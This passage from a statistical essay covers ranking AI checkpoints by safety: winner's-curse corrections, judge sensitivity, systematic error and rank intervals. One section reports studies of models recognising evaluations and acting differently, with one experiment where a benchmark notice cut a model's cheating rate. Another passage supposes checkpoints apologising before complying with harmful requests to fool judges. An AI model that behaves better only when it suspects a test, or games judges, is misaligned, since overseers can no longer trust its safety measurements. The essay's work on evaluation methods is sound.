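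Shrinkage with the right prior removes the bias, but the team needs to know the prior. It can estimate the prior's variance, $s^2$, by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the measured scores. Three checkpoints are too few for this. For A, B and C, the variance of the scores is 0.3 squared points and the average error variance is 6.2, so the estimate is negative. Checkpoints from earlier training runs are probably a better source.

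Using old results as a prior can improve a ranking or make it worse. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and then changed each one slightly, as an update might. The true ranking changed in about 86% of the simulated updates. A prior built from a few old results improved the ranking when the updated models had been tested only a little. But once more new data had accumulated, a prior containing 16 old trials made the ranking worse than using no old results.

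### The RULER report

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the winner's curse in tests of language models. It proposes that leaderboards publish a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER) next to the raw ranking. RULER starts from the same kind of table as a safety test, with tasks as the rows.

The program draws $m$ rows at random with replacement, ranks all the models on them, and repeats this 5,000 times. By default, $m$ is $N^{0.9}$, rounded down, where $N$ is the number of tasks, so a 500-task test gives resamples of 268. Drawing whole rows keeps the covariance between models tested on the same tasks. Hall and Miller recommend resampling every column separately for some gene data, where the columns depend on each other only weakly, but that advice doesn't suit checkpoints from one training run.

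One output is the rank probability matrix, which shows how often each model took each place. Its first column is the closest thing in RULER to a probability of being the best. The program also uses the matrix to work out an 80% range of ranks for each model, and it groups neighbouring models into a tier if their ranges all share at least one rank.

The other output is a correction to the scores. For the model in place $k$, the estimated inflation is

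$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average of (score in the resample} - \text{score on the full test)},$$

where the average is over whichever models took place $k$ in the resamples. The full test plays the part of the truth, so the program can see how much luck the winner of each resample had. The square root scales the result down, because a small resample contains more luck than the full test. The correction belongs to a place in the ranking and not to a model, and RULER keeps the original order even if the corrected scores would change it.

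Xu and colleagues applied this to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. The snapshot had 173 entries and 500 tasks. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry, at 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries were in the top tier.

The leaders' score was inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. The estimate for first place alone was 1.12 points, but RULER averages the corrections for tied entries. Seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

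The same analysis of 14 benchmarks found corrections for first place of between 0.09 and 3.86 points. They exceeded one point on seven benchmarks, and on 12 the top tier contained more than one model. Some of the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Correction to the top score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 points | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 points | 5 |
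| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 points | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 points | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 points | 2 |

The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest corrections, and many safety tests have only a few dozen prompts per category of harm. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to keep the expected inflation below half a point.

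To check the correction, they split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Averaged across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction was less successful on LiveBench instruction following, where it reduced the error from 7.8 points to 3.2.

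A simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true scores were known, compared RULER's correction with other methods. The winner's uncorrected score was 1.41 points too high on average. RULER's correction reduced this error to 0.21 points, the ordinary bootstrap to 0.46, and shrinkage towards a prior fitted to all the models only to 1.10. Shrinkage probably did so little because the 173 entries ranged from very weak to very strong, and a prior that wide hardly moves any score. A prior for checkpoints from one training run would be much narrower.

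Xu and colleagues prove that the correction works when models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. They call this an idealisation, and it excludes the same middle range of gaps as Hall and Miller's condition. Their own two-model example falls outside it. With true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the better model would win practically every fresh test, but it comes first in only 97% of the resamples. The correction subtracts 0.18 points from the winner's score, which is inflated by less than 0.01 points. The method does much better with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5%. It cuts the average inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22, and the better model comes first in 54% of the resamples, when it would win 57% of fresh tests.

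The tiers are less stable than the corrections. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between results on tasks from the same software repository, the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Part of the drop may come from the method, because the clustered version doesn't use small resamples.

A developer could run RULER on checkpoints that have all answered the same prompts, but not on A, B and C, since C has answered only 100. The numbers in the first column also need care, because RULER's resamples are smaller than the full set of prompts. For checkpoints D and E, which shared 1,000 prompts, the exact formula gave D an 89% chance of being safer. RULER's resamples would have 501 prompts, and D would win about $\Phi(0.71 \times 1.23) = 81\%$ of them.

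If the true gaps between checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, equal to the standard error of the measured gap, the posterior probability that D is safer is also 81%. Drawing fewer prompts therefore has much the same effect on a pair as a prior belief that the two are similar. However, a team can debate whether 0.8 points is sensible for its own checkpoints, while the exponent of 0.9 is unrelated to them.

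### Using the same test again and again

So far we have assumed that each candidate is tested once. Many teams run the same safety test after every stage of training and keep the version that scores best, so luck can build up in the winning score. Hu and Tang studied this in systems that improve themselves. In each of up to 20 rounds, a Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang measured how good each version really was on another 600 questions not used for selection.

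In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, the loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 points and zero.

The winner's curse formula accurately predicted the average overstatement in the scores of versions accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, the scores were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the formula, adjusted for the fact that only improvements were accepted, predicted 9.0. It was less reliable for individual tasks. On a task that involved sorting banking queries, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0. The formula doesn't strictly apply after the first round because it assumes fresh questions each time.

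An acceptance rule that shrank each measured gain towards a prior from a pilot run did no better over whole runs than keeping the version with the best score, and it did significantly worse on one mathematics task. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. Given a fixed shortlist and a pool of unused questions, its method repeatedly splits the pool, uses one part to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice, and averages the results. The proof covers rules that spread the choice smoothly over the candidates. A rule that always takes the top score needs an extra condition, because its choice can switch abruptly when candidates are nearly tied.

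### Checking the probabilities

Probabilities are calibrated if things given a 35% chance happen about 35% of the time. Hariri and colleagues provide a simple check with two simulated models whose true scores were 60.8% and 62.1%. Both answered the same 30 questions over and over. The table compares the confidence that their formula gives for a typical result with how often the better model really came out ahead:

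| Answers to each question | Stated confidence | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | about 87% | 83.7% |
| 199 | 95% | 94.7% |
| 285 | 97.5% | 96.9% |

The figures are close, and they show how much testing a gap of 1.3 points needs. But this comparison checks only the standard errors for one fixed pair of models. Whether the prior is right depends on how large the gaps between candidates usually are, which the comparison can't show.

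A team could test the prior by simulating many sets of checkpoints with a realistic spread of true safety, running a simulated evaluation on each set, and counting how often the candidates given a certain probability were really the safest. For pairs, this frequency can be calculated exactly. If true gaps have the same standard deviation as the error in the measured gap, checkpoints given a 90% chance of being safer under the flat prior are really safer 82% of the time, and those given 99% are safer 95% of the time. The flat prior makes the leading checkpoint's probability too high, and the error grows as the candidates become more alike.

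Real results are more convincing than simulated ones. A developer with several old training runs whose checkpoints all answered 5,000 prompts can calculate the probabilities from only 500 of the prompts, then see which checkpoint leads on the other 4,500. The leader on those 4,500 may not be the safest, so the prediction should be about which checkpoint will lead on them. This only requires adding the covariance matrix of the errors on the 4,500 prompts to the posterior covariance matrix.

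The check needs roughly 100 independent comparisons to tell a true rate of 82% from a stated 90%, and different random splits of one test aren't independent because they reuse the same answers. A developer with only a few old runs could still compare two priors by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Neither check can detect a fault that affects all 5,000 prompts alike, such as a judge that scores a certain kind of harmful answer as a refusal.

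## Systematic errors that the probability does not include

A judge that mistakes some harmful answers for refusals will keep making that mistake however many prompts the team adds. The extra prompts still shrink the standard error, so the calculated probability moves towards 100%, even if the test measures something other than safety, such as politeness. Checkpoint D scored 80% and checkpoint E 79% on the same 1,000 prompts, which gave D an 89% probability of being safer. If the scores stayed the same, that probability would be 99% with 4,000 prompts and over 99.9% with 10,000.

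To see which mistakes matter, write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$m_i = \theta_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is its true safety, $e_i$ is the chance error and $b_i$ is the systematic error. More prompts reduce only $e_i$. The comparison between D and E depends on $b_D - b_E$, so an error that affects both equally cancels. If the test prompts are trickier than what people really type and cost each checkpoint five points, D is still safer with probability 89%. A judge that misses one harmful answer in four from either checkpoint would raise D's score to 85% and E's to 84.25%, which narrows the gap but leaves D ahead. Shared errors like these matter when the team asks whether the winner is safe enough to release. The ranking itself is at risk only when an error favours one candidate over another.

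### The judge's instructions

Most safety tests use an AI judge to label the answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, six models answered each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions. The instructions varied in whether they told the judge to assess each claim separately or the answer as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 sets used the same definition of harm.

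| Target model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |

The answers never changed, so the judge alone accounts for DeepSeek V3's 24-point range. Most of the variation came from simple rewording. The rates moved by 13.4 points on average across all 12 versions, and by 10.8 points between wordings of the same combination. One of the strictest wordings called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", where another wording used "senior AI safety evaluator".

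The order of the models changed much less than the rates. DeepSeek V3 always came last, and MiniMax M2 always came first, apart from one tie with GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places with Kimi K2.5 under one version and with GLM-5 under two. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings, was 0.89. But first place was less secure than these results suggest. When the study redrew the 400 requests at random, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the judge's instructions in 51.5% of the redraws, although the paper describes MiniMax's position as stable.

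The study's rates also show how much of the judge's error two models share. Across the 12 versions, the rates for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the standard deviation of the gap between them was only 2.4 points, because strict instructions raised both rates. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 shared almost none of this error, since the standard deviation was 8.8 points for DeepSeek's rate and 8.2 for the gap. Two checkpoints from one training run probably share at least as much of the error as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do. But 2.4 points is still three times the standard error of the gap between D and E.

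Nearly all the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their rates moved by 39.6 points, and no other category moved by more than 5.4. A team that mainly cares about weapons or fraud could leave out the copyright requests and get much steadier rates from the judge. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions gave the right rates.

### Apologies and other superficial features

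Judges also react to features of an answer that have nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models on answers to 576 prompts on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one experiment, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the original by 49, and Command R Plus was close to neutral.

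A more realistic experiment used answers from two different models and added the apology to every answer from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and fell by 8 with Command R. Swapping the order of the two answers had an even larger effect with some judges, with a shift of 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. They also had to pick the safer of two answers in the experiments, while a test of checkpoints usually labels each answer separately. The order effect wouldn't arise in such a test, but the apology effect still could. If a model learns late in training to apologize before it complies with a harmful request, a judge that rates apologetic answers as safer would give the later checkpoints higher scores. A larger test would then make the later checkpoints' lead look more certain.

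Comparing the judge with human labels may not reveal that it is scoring apologies rather than safety. If most of the safe answers in the labelled set contain an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement weren't necessarily harder to sway. Panels of several judges improved both agreement and robustness, but apologies and other features still influenced even the best panel.

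### Several kinds of safety

Even a perfect judge leaves the team to decide how much each kind of harm should count. Suppose that half of the 1,000 prompts for D and E were about fraud and half about weapons:

| | Fraud | Weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| E | 80% | 78% | 79% |

If the standard error of the gap is about 1.15 points within each half, D is almost certainly safer on fraud, and E is safer on weapons with probability 96%. The 89% probability that D is safer overall holds only if fraud and weapons count equally. It falls to 50% if weapons count twice as much as fraud, because the weighted scores are then equal, and to 20% if weapons count four times as much. The right weights depend on how bad each harm is and how often people will ask for it, so more testing can't determine them.

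Real models differ between domains by much more than this. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 commercial models 25 prompts in each of 10 safety domains, then dropped 24 prompts on which the automated scoring was inconsistent. Average scores across the models ranged from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Some of the models' results:

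| Model | Mean of 10 domains | Median | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 97.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 98.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 85.3% | 40.9% |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 40.9% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 has the best mean score and Claude Sonnet 4 the best median. Grok 3 ranks 13th by mean but ties for second when models are ranked by their weakest domain, a measure a developer might use if one serious gap is enough to cause trouble. Leaving out each model's weakest domain would drop Haiku from first to fifth.

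These differences are partly noise. With about 22 prompts in a domain, scores of 45.5% and 40.9% differ by one answer. Contreras, who works for the company behind the testing tool, found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, which of the 20 models is safest in these data depends on the weight given to each domain.

A team can calculate the probability of being safest in each domain, and again for each reasonable set of weights across domains. A weighted average of Gaussian estimates is also Gaussian, so the same formulas apply. If the same checkpoint leads under every set of weights, the choice of weights doesn't matter. Otherwise, the leader depends on values that people disagree about, and a single overall probability hides this.

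### When a model recognises the test

A test can also mislead if the model detects it and behaves differently. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that a model Anthropic released in November 2026 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

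Anthropic also looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity. An automated judge, working from an investigator's review of each audit transcript, scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the score reached the level at which awareness affected a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Because the problem differs between models, it can't be expected to cancel in a comparison. The figures don't establish the size or even the direction of the effect on a safety score, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

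A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In it, peralice gave two models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%, so the newer model's lead doubled from 23 points to 46. The finding is directly relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The experiment took only a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

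Anthropic was less worried about the size of the effect in the past, writing of the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness of tests had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

For checkpoints from one run, the main danger is probably that later checkpoints are better at recognising tests. They would then score better than their behaviour with real users warrants. The team could check for this by running every checkpoint with and without a line like the one in the experiment and comparing how much each checkpoint's score changes.

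### Adding the error to the variance

The probability can include systematic errors if the team widens the Gaussian estimates. It describes the systematic errors with a covariance matrix $B$ and uses $V + B$ wherever the earlier formulas have $V$. For D and E this gives

$$p_D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_D - m_E}{\sqrt{V_{DD} + V_{EE} - 2V_{DE} + B_{DD} + B_{EE} - 2B_{DE}}}\right).$$

Suppose that each checkpoint has an independent systematic error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the gap rises from 0.66 to $0.66 + 9 + 9 = 18.66$ squared points, its standard deviation is 4.32 points, and D's probability of being safer falls from 89% to 59%. Other values give:

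| Systematic error of each checkpoint | Probability with 1,000 prompts | Probability with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 points | 82% | 91% |
| 1 point | 73% | 76% |
| 2 points | 63% | 64% |
| 3 points | 59% | 59% |

With this correction, the test can no longer distinguish small differences between models. If the systematic error is 3 points, using ten times as many prompts hardly changes the result, and D would need a lead of 5.3 points to return to 89%. These figures assume that the two models' errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, as they might when one judge scores similar models, D's probability would be 74%.

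With more than two candidates, the correction can change which one is most likely to be the safest. Checkpoint C, which had answered only 100 prompts, had the highest probability among A, B and C, at 35%. Adding an independent error of 3 points to each checkpoint lowers C's probability to 31% and raises A's and B's to 34% each, because C's extra uncertainty is now a smaller share of the total.

Adding variance to the estimates assumes that the error is equally likely to favour either candidate. If the team knows that its judge overrates apologetic responses and that D apologises more, it should lower D's score instead, and add variance only for its uncertainty about the size of the correction.

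### Who sets the number

The 3 points are an assumption, and the table shows how much the probability depends on it. A team that prefers D could choose 0.5 points and report 82%, while a team that wants to delay the release could choose 3 and call the result a toss-up. People who did not train the candidates, ideally an outside evaluator, should therefore set the number before anyone sees the scores.

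The team can estimate the judge's part of $B$ directly from the answers it already has. It can have several judges label those answers, each with several versions of the instructions, and calculate the covariance of the candidates' scores across versions. If the gap between D and E had the same standard deviation as the gap between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.4 points, D would have a 65% probability of being safer than E.

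Other parts of $B$ are harder to estimate. A developer could check how well test prompts represent real use by comparing earlier releases' test scores with the rate of harmful answers in a reviewed sample of their real conversations. With only a few releases, the estimate would be rough, and it may not apply to newer models if older ones were worse at recognising tests. Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are accurate, since they may all share a weakness. The measured errors will therefore usually add up to less than the real total.

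Given this much doubt, a single corrected probability is hard to defend. It is more useful to report the probability for several sizes of error and the size at which the conclusion would change. For example, D's probability falls below 75% once each checkpoint has an independent error of about 0.9 points. A reader who thinks the judge's errors are larger than that can then discount the result.

### Why splitting the prompts does not help

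Choosing a checkpoint on one half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half removes the part of the winner's curse that comes from chance. It doesn't remove a systematic error, because the same error affects both halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this for a related problem, in which an organisation uses a statistical model both to choose a policy and to predict how well the policy will work.

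The simplest example has one setting that can take any value from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily to a peak and then drops to zero at 1. If the peak is at 0.9, a straight line through the origin fits the data well almost everywhere, but it keeps rising past the peak. The line's highest prediction is therefore at 1, where it predicts 95% of the true peak and the real outcome is zero. This is misspecification, which means the model has the wrong form for what it describes. With unlimited data, both halves of a split would produce the same line and the same mistake.

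Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated that its choices raised employment by around 60%.

The result applies to checkpoints only by analogy. Bastani and colleagues note that the usual corrections work well for a short list of options when the measurements are unbiased. The list of checkpoints is short, but a judge that favours some of them biases the measurements. Suppose ten checkpoints have true safeties with a standard deviation of 1 point and independent systematic errors with the same standard deviation. Even with unlimited prompts, the winner's score would be too high by 1.1 points on average, and testing on new prompts would not reduce this error.

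To detect the error, the team has to change the judge as well as the prompts. It could choose the checkpoint with one judge, then have people read a sample of answers from the leading candidates without telling them which checkpoint wrote each one. A second AI judge is cheaper, but it may have the same weakness as the first. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which come from different companies, both strongly preferred the answer with the added apology.

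## Comparison with rank intervals, average ranks and tiers

A developer could report a range of possible ranks for each checkpoint, an average rank, or a few groups of checkpoints that the test can't tell apart, instead of the probability of being safest. The same test results can put different checkpoints at the top, depending on which of these the developer reports.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

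A rank interval is the range of ranks a candidate could plausibly hold at a stated confidence. The usual way to build one starts with a one-sided test on every pair. For checkpoints $i$ and $j$, whose scores differ by $m_i - m_j$ with a standard error of $s_{ij}$, the p-value is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{s_{ij}}\right).$$

It measures how often chance alone would put $i$ at least this far ahead if the two were equally safe. Under a flat prior it is also the posterior probability that $j$ is the safer one, so D's 89% chance of being safer than E corresponds to a p-value of 11%. If the p-value is low enough, $i$ counts as significantly safer than $j$. The best and worst plausible ranks among $n$ candidates, with rank 1 as the safest, are then

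$$L_i = 1 + \#\{j \text{ significantly safer than } i\}, \qquad U_i = n - \#\{j \text{ significantly less safe than } i\}.$$

Suppose that two more checkpoints, F and G, answered the same 1,000 prompts as D and E and scored 78% and 76%. Suppose also that the gap between any two scores has a standard error of 0.81 points. To find D's worst plausible rank, the team tests whether D is safer than each of the others. The p-values are 11% for E, 0.7% for F and almost zero for G.

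A 95% interval allows an error of 2.5% at each end. If the team compared all three p-values with 2.5%, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 7.5%. Holm's correction prevents this by making the first tests harder to pass. The smallest p-value must be below 0.83% (2.5%/3), the next below 1.25% (2.5%/2), and the last below 2.5%, and the team stops at the first failure. D passes the tests against G and F but fails the one against E, so it is second at worst. No rival is significantly safer than D, so D could also be first.

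| Checkpoint | Score | 95% rank interval | Probability of being safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 1 to 2 | 89% |
| E | 79% | 1 to 3 | 11% |
| F | 78% | 2 to 3 | 0.4% |
| G | 76% | 4 | under 0.1% |

The rank intervals for D and E both include first place, although D is about eight times as likely to be first. However, the intervals describe F and G much better than the last column does, and they need no prior. For checkpoints A, B and C, no pairwise test comes close to significance, and all three intervals run from 1 to 3. These intervals summarize the evidence fairly, but they don't help a team that has to choose one of the three to release.

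The tests have to use the gaps between scores. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* warns that ranks inferred from each model's own confidence interval are generally invalid, because a rank depends only on comparisons between models. The paper also distinguishes marginal from simultaneous intervals. A marginal interval contains the true rank of one given model at least 95% of the time, while simultaneous intervals contain the true ranks of all the models at once at least that often. A team needs simultaneous intervals if its decision depends on several models' ranks.

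The intervals in the table are marginal. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, point out that marginal coverage is not enough when someone picks a model because of its rank, as a team choosing a checkpoint does. Applying Holm's correction to all 12 one-sided tests gives simultaneous intervals, which are wider, at 1 to 3 for D and E, 1 to 4 for F, and 3 to 4 for G.

Many published rank intervals come from a bootstrap instead of pairwise tests. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. The standard for ties is demanding, because the interval for a model tied with two others must contain all three ranks. Real checkpoints hardly ever tie exactly.

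The same paper also predicts a model's rank on a task nobody has tested yet. It builds a rank interval for each existing task, and the predicted interval runs from a low quantile of the lower ends to a high quantile of the upper ends. For safety, the tasks could be categories of harm. If there are eight categories and each one's interval has 95% coverage, even the widest useful prediction, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, guarantees only about 73% coverage for a ninth. The guarantee also assumes that the ninth category comes from the same population as the other eight, which may well be false for new kinds of misuse.

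### Ties and tiers

With enough prompts, a test can separate checkpoints whose difference is too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether one model beats another by more than an indifference margin chosen in advance. They use a margin of two percentage points in their example from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. For the four checkpoints above, a margin of one point makes the marginal intervals as wide as the simultaneous ones.

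*Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to rank medical treatments. Network meta-analysis combines trials that each compared only some of the treatments, so that researchers can compare all of them. The method starts from the smallest difference that would justify preferring one treatment to another. Two treatments tie if the estimated gap between them is smaller than that difference, or if the gap's confidence interval extends past that difference in both directions. Otherwise, the treatment with the better estimate ranks higher. This can happen on rather weak evidence, because the interval can include zero as long as it extends past the smallest difference in only one direction.

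If the smallest worthwhile difference is 1.5 points, D ties with E and E ties with F, but D beats F. Ties therefore don't sort the checkpoints into neat groups. Evrenoglou and colleagues deal with this by giving each treatment an ability $\psi$ and fitting

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\psi_i}{\psi_i + \psi_j + \nu\sqrt{\psi_i\psi_j}},$$

where $\nu$ reflects how common ties are. The abilities then give a single order.

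Sorting models into tiers requires a cutoff. RULER puts neighbouring models in one tier when their rank intervals all share a rank. If the team applied this rule to the marginal intervals in the table, D, E and F would form the top tier because all three could be second. A reader who saw only the tiers would not learn that D is significantly safer than F. Tiers can warn people not to read much into small differences, but I would not choose a checkpoint at random from within a tier.

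### Average ranks

Medical researchers often summarise a ranking with SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve. Let $F_i(r)$ be the probability that candidate $i$ has rank $r$ or better. Then

$$\mathrm{SUCRA}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n-1} F_i(r) = \frac{n - \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{rank}_i]}{n-1}.$$

The average rank can be expressed on a reversed scale, where 1 means a model is certainly first and 0 means it is certainly last. Across the candidate models, these values always average one half.

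A candidate's rank is one plus the number of rivals that are safer, so its expected rank is one plus the sum of their separate chances of being safer. SUCRA is therefore also the average probability of beating a rival. Gerta Rücker and Guido Schwarzer use this in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* to define the P-score, which needs no simulation:

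$$P_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - m_j}{s_{ij}}\right).$$

The frequentist version averages one minus each one-sided p-value. For ten diabetes treatments, including placebo, it agreed with SUCRA to within about 0.01.

For A, B and C, the probabilities of each rank and the averages are:

| Checkpoint | First | Second | Third | Average rank | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
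| A | 32.3% | 44.8% | 22.9% | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| B | 32.3% | 44.8% | 22.9% | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| C | 35.3% | 10.5% | 54.2% | 2.19 | 0.41 |

C is the most likely to be first and by far the most likely to be last. SUCRA reflects both probabilities and ranks C below A and B, which matches the order of the measured scores. Rücker and Schwarzer found that SUCRA mostly follows the point estimates, and concluded that neither SUCRA nor the P-score has a major advantage over confidence intervals.

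An order based on SUCRA can also look more certain than it is. Wigle, Béliveau and colleagues (2024), in *Precision of Treatment Hierarchy*, compare two invented sets of four treatments. One has SUCRA values of 0.411, 0.472, 0.530 and 0.586, and the other has 0.005, 0.334, 0.667 and 0.994. Both give the same order, but the first set comes from four heavily overlapping estimates and the second from four that are almost completely separate. Their measure of certainty, POTH, is the variance of the SUCRA values divided by the largest variance possible for that number of candidates:

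$$\mathrm{POTH} = \frac{12(n-1)}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\mathrm{SUCRA}_i - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

POTH is 0.03 for the first set and 0.98 for the second. It is also 0.03 for A, B and C. If C had given only 40 safe answers out of 100, its place at the bottom would be nearly certain and POTH would be 0.75, with the remaining doubt due to the tie between A and B. The point ranking is the same in both cases, so readers would learn a good deal from seeing POTH as well. They wouldn't learn which places are uncertain, although Wigle and colleagues also calculate POTH for subsets, such as the top few treatments.

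### Why the least-tested candidate can come first

The main objection to the probability of being best is that it can be highest for the candidate researchers know least about. C has the highest probability of being safest, 35%, because the team tested it on only 100 prompts. If C had scored the same 79% on 1,600 prompts, that probability would be 12%.

*Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* illustrates the extreme case, in which there is no evidence at all, with an invented drug called Brexitocin. The paper gives the drug a 50% chance of being the most effective treatment in the network and a 50% chance of being the least effective. An untested checkpoint modeled as a Gaussian with an enormous variance would get the same result.

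This is partly due to the prior. Safety scores range from 0% to 100%, and if every value were equally likely for the untested checkpoint, its chance of being safer than both A and B would be only 19%. A prior that makes similar scores more likely for checkpoints from the same run weakens the objection further, but C still had a slight lead under the prior of this kind used earlier.

Rücker and Schwarzer make a related criticism with only two treatments. Treatment 1 has an estimated effect of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and treatment 2 has an estimated effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Treatment 1 has a 59% chance of being better. But its 95% interval contains all of treatment 2's, and it has an 11% chance of an effect below −2, compared with 2% for treatment 2. Rücker and Schwarzer think the natural conclusion is that there is no evidence of a difference.

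However, the first treatment leads only because its estimate is higher. With just two candidates, extra uncertainty can't change which one leads. Checkpoint A also has a 59% chance of being safer than C, and A is the well-tested one in that pair. The example shows that 59% is weak evidence, and that readers can't tell from the number alone which estimate is less certain.

The diabetes data show how the problem appears with more candidates. The outcome is a measure of long-term blood sugar, from 26 studies:

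| Treatment | Probability of first place | Probability of a top-three place | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone | 41% | 90% | 0.890 |
| Pioglitazone | 23% | 64% | 0.773 |
| Metformin | 15% | 67% | 0.780 |

Pioglitazone is more likely than metformin to rank first but less likely to rank in the top three. Its lead for first place is probably due mainly to its much less precise estimate. Both drugs have worse point estimates than rosiglitazone, so either would have to be better than estimated to rank first, and this is more likely for the drug with the less precise estimate. Rücker and Schwarzer attribute the lead to a slightly better point estimate, but the two drugs' estimates are identical to two decimal places.

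The measures differ more in the comparison of clot-dissolving drugs. Of the eight treatments, G had the highest chance of being the most effective, at 51.7%, but it also had a 14.4% chance of being the least effective. B and E had almost no chance of being the least effective, and their average ranks of 2.3 and 2.6 were better than G's 3.0. A doctor who saw only the first-place probabilities would choose G, accepting a real risk of the worst treatment for a benefit too small to notice.

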